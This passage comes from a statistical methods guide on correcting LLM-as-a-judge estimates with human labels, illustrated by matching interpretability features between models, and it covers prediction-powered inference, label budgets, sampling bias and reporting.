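A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely the model's verdicts follow people's. Here it is about 0.63, which reduces the standard error to 0.027.

The table compares the methods for this judge and for one that is wrong on 5% of matching pairs and 5% of non-matching pairs. Both cases use 200 human labels and 5,000 separate model labels. The figures in brackets are the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a model.

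| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.75 | Wrong on 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.035 (200) | 0.035 (200) |
| Error-rate correction | 0.042 (140) | 0.019 (700) |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.030 (270) | 0.017 (830) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.027 (340) | 0.017 (900) |

With the weaker judge, the error-rate correction is less precise than simply averaging the 200 human verdicts, because dividing by 0.65 magnifies every sampling error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that a judge equally accurate on both kinds of pair must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to be more precise than human verdicts alone, even with unlimited model labels. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers. None met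 the condition there, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on a different benchmark.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that plain prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the error-rate correction in large samples, provided that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. When they kept only about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison from Chatbot Arena votes, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the error-rate correction, which covers most of the possible range.

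Their results also apply to judges that give grades. The researcher can replace each grade with the average human verdict for that grade, so the grades don't have to be evenly spaced.

### How many human labels to buy

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn these formulas into a planning tool. When model labels are plentiful, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly the square of the correlation between its verdicts and people's. The weaker judge in the example has a correlation of 0.65 with people, so it saves about 42%. Adapting their formula to a 95% margin of error, and assuming that 46% of pairs match and the model grades 5,000, gives these approximate numbers of human labels:

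| Margin of error | People alone | With the weaker judge | With the judge wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 380 | 230 | 80 |
| 3 percentage points | 1,060 | 660 | 240 |

The figure of 80 pairs should be treated with caution. A judge wrong on 5% of pairs will make only about four errors in a sample of that size, and the formulas rely on approximations that work poorly with so few errors.

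Whether a stronger judge is worth the money depends on the price of human labels. Suppose Fable is a better judge than Haiku. Using Fable instead of Haiku to compare the examples for all 5,000 pairs costs about $150 more. For a margin of 5 points, it saves 150 human labels, worth about $60 at the assumed rate for trained raters or $750 at the rate for researchers. For a margin of 3 points, it saves about 420 labels, worth $175 or $2,100 at the same rates.

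Paying for more model labels is rarely worthwhile. With 200 human labels, having the weaker judge grade 50,000 pairs instead of 5,000 reduces the plain method's standard error only from 0.0302 to 0.0295. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so extra money is better spent on human labels for new pairs.

### Samples and comparisons that break the correction

Above all, the human sample has to be random. If the researcher picks pairs that look interesting, or raters skip difficult ones, the human-minus-model difference in the sample won't match the difference in the remaining pairs. The researcher can still sample some similarity bands more heavily than others, as long as they choose pairs at random within each band and apply the correction to each band before weighting the results.

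The pairs used for validation are often a poor choice for this purpose, because they contain extra matches or extra hard negatives. Suppose that 80% of the human-labelled pairs are true matches, compared with 46% of the study's pairs. The judge with 0.90 sensitivity and 0.75 specificity would accept 77% of the labelled pairs, so the human-minus-model difference would be +3 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference would then raise the model's estimate of the study's match rate from 55% to 58%, although the true rate is 46%.

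Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction still works in this case, because it requires only that sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. This helps when a researcher has to reuse old labels. But a set with many hard negatives also changes the specificity. If the judge rejects 75% of ordinary non-matching pairs but only 50% of hard negatives, using the second figure gives (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or about 13%, a plausible result that is 33 points too low.

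Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model's predictions don't depend on the labelled data, so the researcher can't have used the 200 pairs to adjust the prompt. The researcher must also use the same judge version and prompt for both sets. If the sample includes each feature's three nearest neighbours, the pairs aren't independent, so the researcher should draw features at random and keep each feature's pairs together when calculating the interval.

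All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct. If raters miss a tenth of the true matches, the corrected rate will be too low by a tenth, no matter how large the sample is.

Comparing two matching methods takes more care than estimating one method's match rate, because the judge's accuracy may differ between them. Suppose that both methods find true matches for 46% of features, but one proposes mostly single-word features and the other mostly abstract ones. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, while its specificity is 0.90 for the first method's pairs and 0.60 for the second's. The judge therefore accepts 47% of the first method's pairs and 63% of the second's. A researcher who corrects both rates with the average specificity of 0.75 will report 34% and 59%. The correction widens the gap from 16 points to 25, although the true rates are equal.

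Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model put Gemma 15 points ahead, the right direction but about three times the true gap.

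Each side of a comparison therefore needs its own human labels. Where two matching methods propose partners for the same features, people should judge both partners for each feature in the sample, so that the difference can be analysed feature by feature. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied such comparisons between machine-translation systems and found that the paired design was generally more efficient. The share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and model *differences*, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels. A model judge can agree closely with people on single pairs and still save few labels if it can't tell which of two decent partners is better.

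### Working in stages

The numerical stage is the cheapest. The researcher finds each feature's nearest neighbours, divides them into similarity bands and draws the 5,000 pairs. If a rule discards any pairs at this stage, the researcher needs to check what it discards. Liu and Deng (2026) did this kind of check for a different task in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They used only the weights to screen for features tied to a coherent cluster of words. In each layer they tested, Llama 3 70B then judged 1,000 features that passed and 1,000 that failed, without seeing the screen's results. The average Cohen's kappa between its judgments and the screen was 0.83. Human judgments would have been stronger evidence for the screen, but including features that failed made it possible to find some that were wrongly rejected.

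A cheap judge then grades every pair in both orders, using activating examples. Pairs with doubtful verdicts go to a stronger judge, which can also see passages that activate only one of the two features. A verdict is doubtful if, for example, it changes with the order, falls in a middle category or is "cannot tell". EleutherAI recommended a similar approach for explanations, using inexpensive methods on all features and more expensive ones to investigate disagreements.

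The cheap judge can also be wrong when its confidence is high, so people should judge a random sample of all 5,000 pairs, including the high-confidence ones. The researcher compares the human verdicts with the final model verdict for each sampled pair, whichever model gave it, and treats the two model judges as a single system when making the correction.

People should also read the pairs that the conclusion depends on. These include every pair a paper presents as an example, every pair in a circuit that supports its main claim, and every pair that someone is about to merge. If there are too many merge candidates to read, the researcher can merge only those in a category where a separate human check found very few errors. The researcher must leave the verdicts from this reading out of the estimated rate, because the pairs are not a random sample.

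At the prices above, Haiku can grade all 5,000 pairs for about $2, and Fable can recheck 1,000 doubtful ones for $30. For about $190, one rater can judge 200 random pairs and 100 important ones, and a second rater can repeat the important pairs and 50 of the random ones. If the raters disagree on 30 of the important pairs, a researcher can settle those in an hour and a half for $150. The total is about $370, less than a tenth of it for the models. Writing and testing the rubric will probably cost more than that.

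### When the experimenter's own reading is enough

Researchers can check whether a matching method is working at all by reading 20 or 30 pairs themselves, without raters. This will reveal a bug, a dictionary full of near-copies or an explainer that describes its own highlighting. Their reading can also support a claim that at least one clear match exists, if the paper prints enough activating examples, including weak ones, for readers to judge the pair.

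A researcher's own check of a small sample of pairs cannot support a claim about how many features match. If 20 randomly chosen pairs all look right, as many as 14% of the pairs in the study could still be wrong. Such a check is also inadequate for comparing the researcher's own method with a rival, deleting features, or claiming that a feature has no counterpart, because the researcher's expectations could decide the close calls. If outside raters are too expensive, a colleague can at least prepare the pairs so that the researcher judges them blind.

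### What to report

Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for studies that use model judges. Adapted to features, and with the details that matching requires, a report should state:

- which sense of "same" it uses, and how it counts "narrower" and "cannot tell" verdicts
- how the researchers chose the pairs, including any similarity threshold and the number of features with no candidate
- which model judged the pairs, on what date, with what prompt, and whether it read explanations or activating examples
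- who the human raters were, what they saw, whether they were blinded and how often they agreed
- how the researchers drew the human sample, how large it was, and whether they had adjusted the prompt on the same pairs
- the full table of human verdicts against model verdicts, with sensitivity, specificity and their intervals
- the raw rate, the corrected rate, the method of correction and a confidence interval, with a note on whether the interval covers the human sample, the model-graded sample and repeated runs of the judge
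- for a comparison, separate human samples and error rates for each side
- the human verdicts on the pairs that carry the conclusion

If the judge is poor, or much better on one side of a comparison than the other, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction with the most favourable result. For the example judge, the main finding could read: "The model called 55% of 5,000 pairs 'same'. People judged 200 other randomly chosen pairs. Using their judgements in a tuned prediction-powered correction, we estimate that 46% match (95% interval 41% to 51%)."
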